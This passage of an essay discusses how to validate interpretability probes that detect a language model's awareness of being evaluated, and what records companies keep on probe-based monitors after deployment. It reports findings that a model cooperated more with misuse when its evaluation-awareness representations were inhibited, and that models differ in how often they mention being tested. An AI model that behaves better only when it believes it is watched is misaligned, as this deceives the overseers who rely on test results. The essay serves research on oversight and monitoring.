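Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on an earlier model by inhibiting the representations it associates with evaluation awareness. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then misbehaved modestly more in some ways, mainly by cooperating with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by thinking about whether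 a request is a test, in which case it would think about this with real requests too.

Thezvi thinks researchers could test the second explanation fairly easily. For example, they could replay real misuse attempts from ordinary traffic. If the second explanation is right, the representations should be active on those attempts too, and inhibiting them should make the model more cooperative. If they are active almost exclusively in staged tests, the first explanation becomes more likely.

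The wording of a report affects how readers respond. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". This is a claim about what can be decoded from the representations, and it could be true because evaluations and real usage are laid out differently. A reader who takes it to mean that the model knows when it is being tested will discount the test results too much. Anthropic's next point, that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour, is more useful for deciding how far to trust the tests.

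A well-validated probe for test awareness would be valuable because what models write about being tested is ambiguous. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that Sol may be less aware of tests, or may be just as aware but show it less. A probe that tracks awareness itself could help decide between these explanations.

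### What to record after deployment

Messick describes validity as an evolving property and validation as a continuing process, because a score may not mean the same thing in new groups and settings. With probes, the model can change too. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ, so the probes for Sol and Terra need separate tests. Training a model against a probe can also change what the score means, and developers must then validate the score again.

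For every flag, the company running a monitor should save the score, the threshold and the versions of the model and probe. It should also save the full reply, including any part the system withheld, since nobody can judge a block without seeing what it stopped. The record should also show what the second check decided, how long the user waited, whether they retried or appealed, and whether the flag counted towards a penalty. Reviewers should judge a sample of these exchanges without seeing the scores.

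They also need to read exchanges that the monitor did not flag, and which ones they read matters a lot. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, a random sample would probably contain none of the 10 true cases that the probe missed. But suppose 8 of the 10 are among the 20,000 exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Reviewers who read a random quarter of those would find two on average, and could multiply the number they found by four to estimate the total in that band.

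This method will miss true cases with very low scores, which may be the kinds nobody thought to test. The company will learn of those cases, if at all, from incident investigations, outside researchers and other monitors. It should run the probe on each case and record the score, even if another safeguard stopped the harm.

The company should break down error rates by language, type of task and type of customer. To test for differences by gender or religion without collecting users' identities, it can change those details in copies of harmless exchanges and rescore them. If the flag rate changes suddenly, the company should label a new sample, because the rate alone cannot show whether attacks have become more common or the probe has started to score ordinary traffic differently.

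Researchers who publish an understanding claim should record the model version, layers and prompts it rests on, the rival explanations they tested, and the decisions that relied on it. They should also record what the claim predicts about the model in ordinary use. For example, if a report concludes that awareness of being tested reduced misbehaviour, researchers should expect the model to misbehave more often in comparable real conversations that it does not take for tests. If it doesn't, they should correct the report and tell the people who relied on it.
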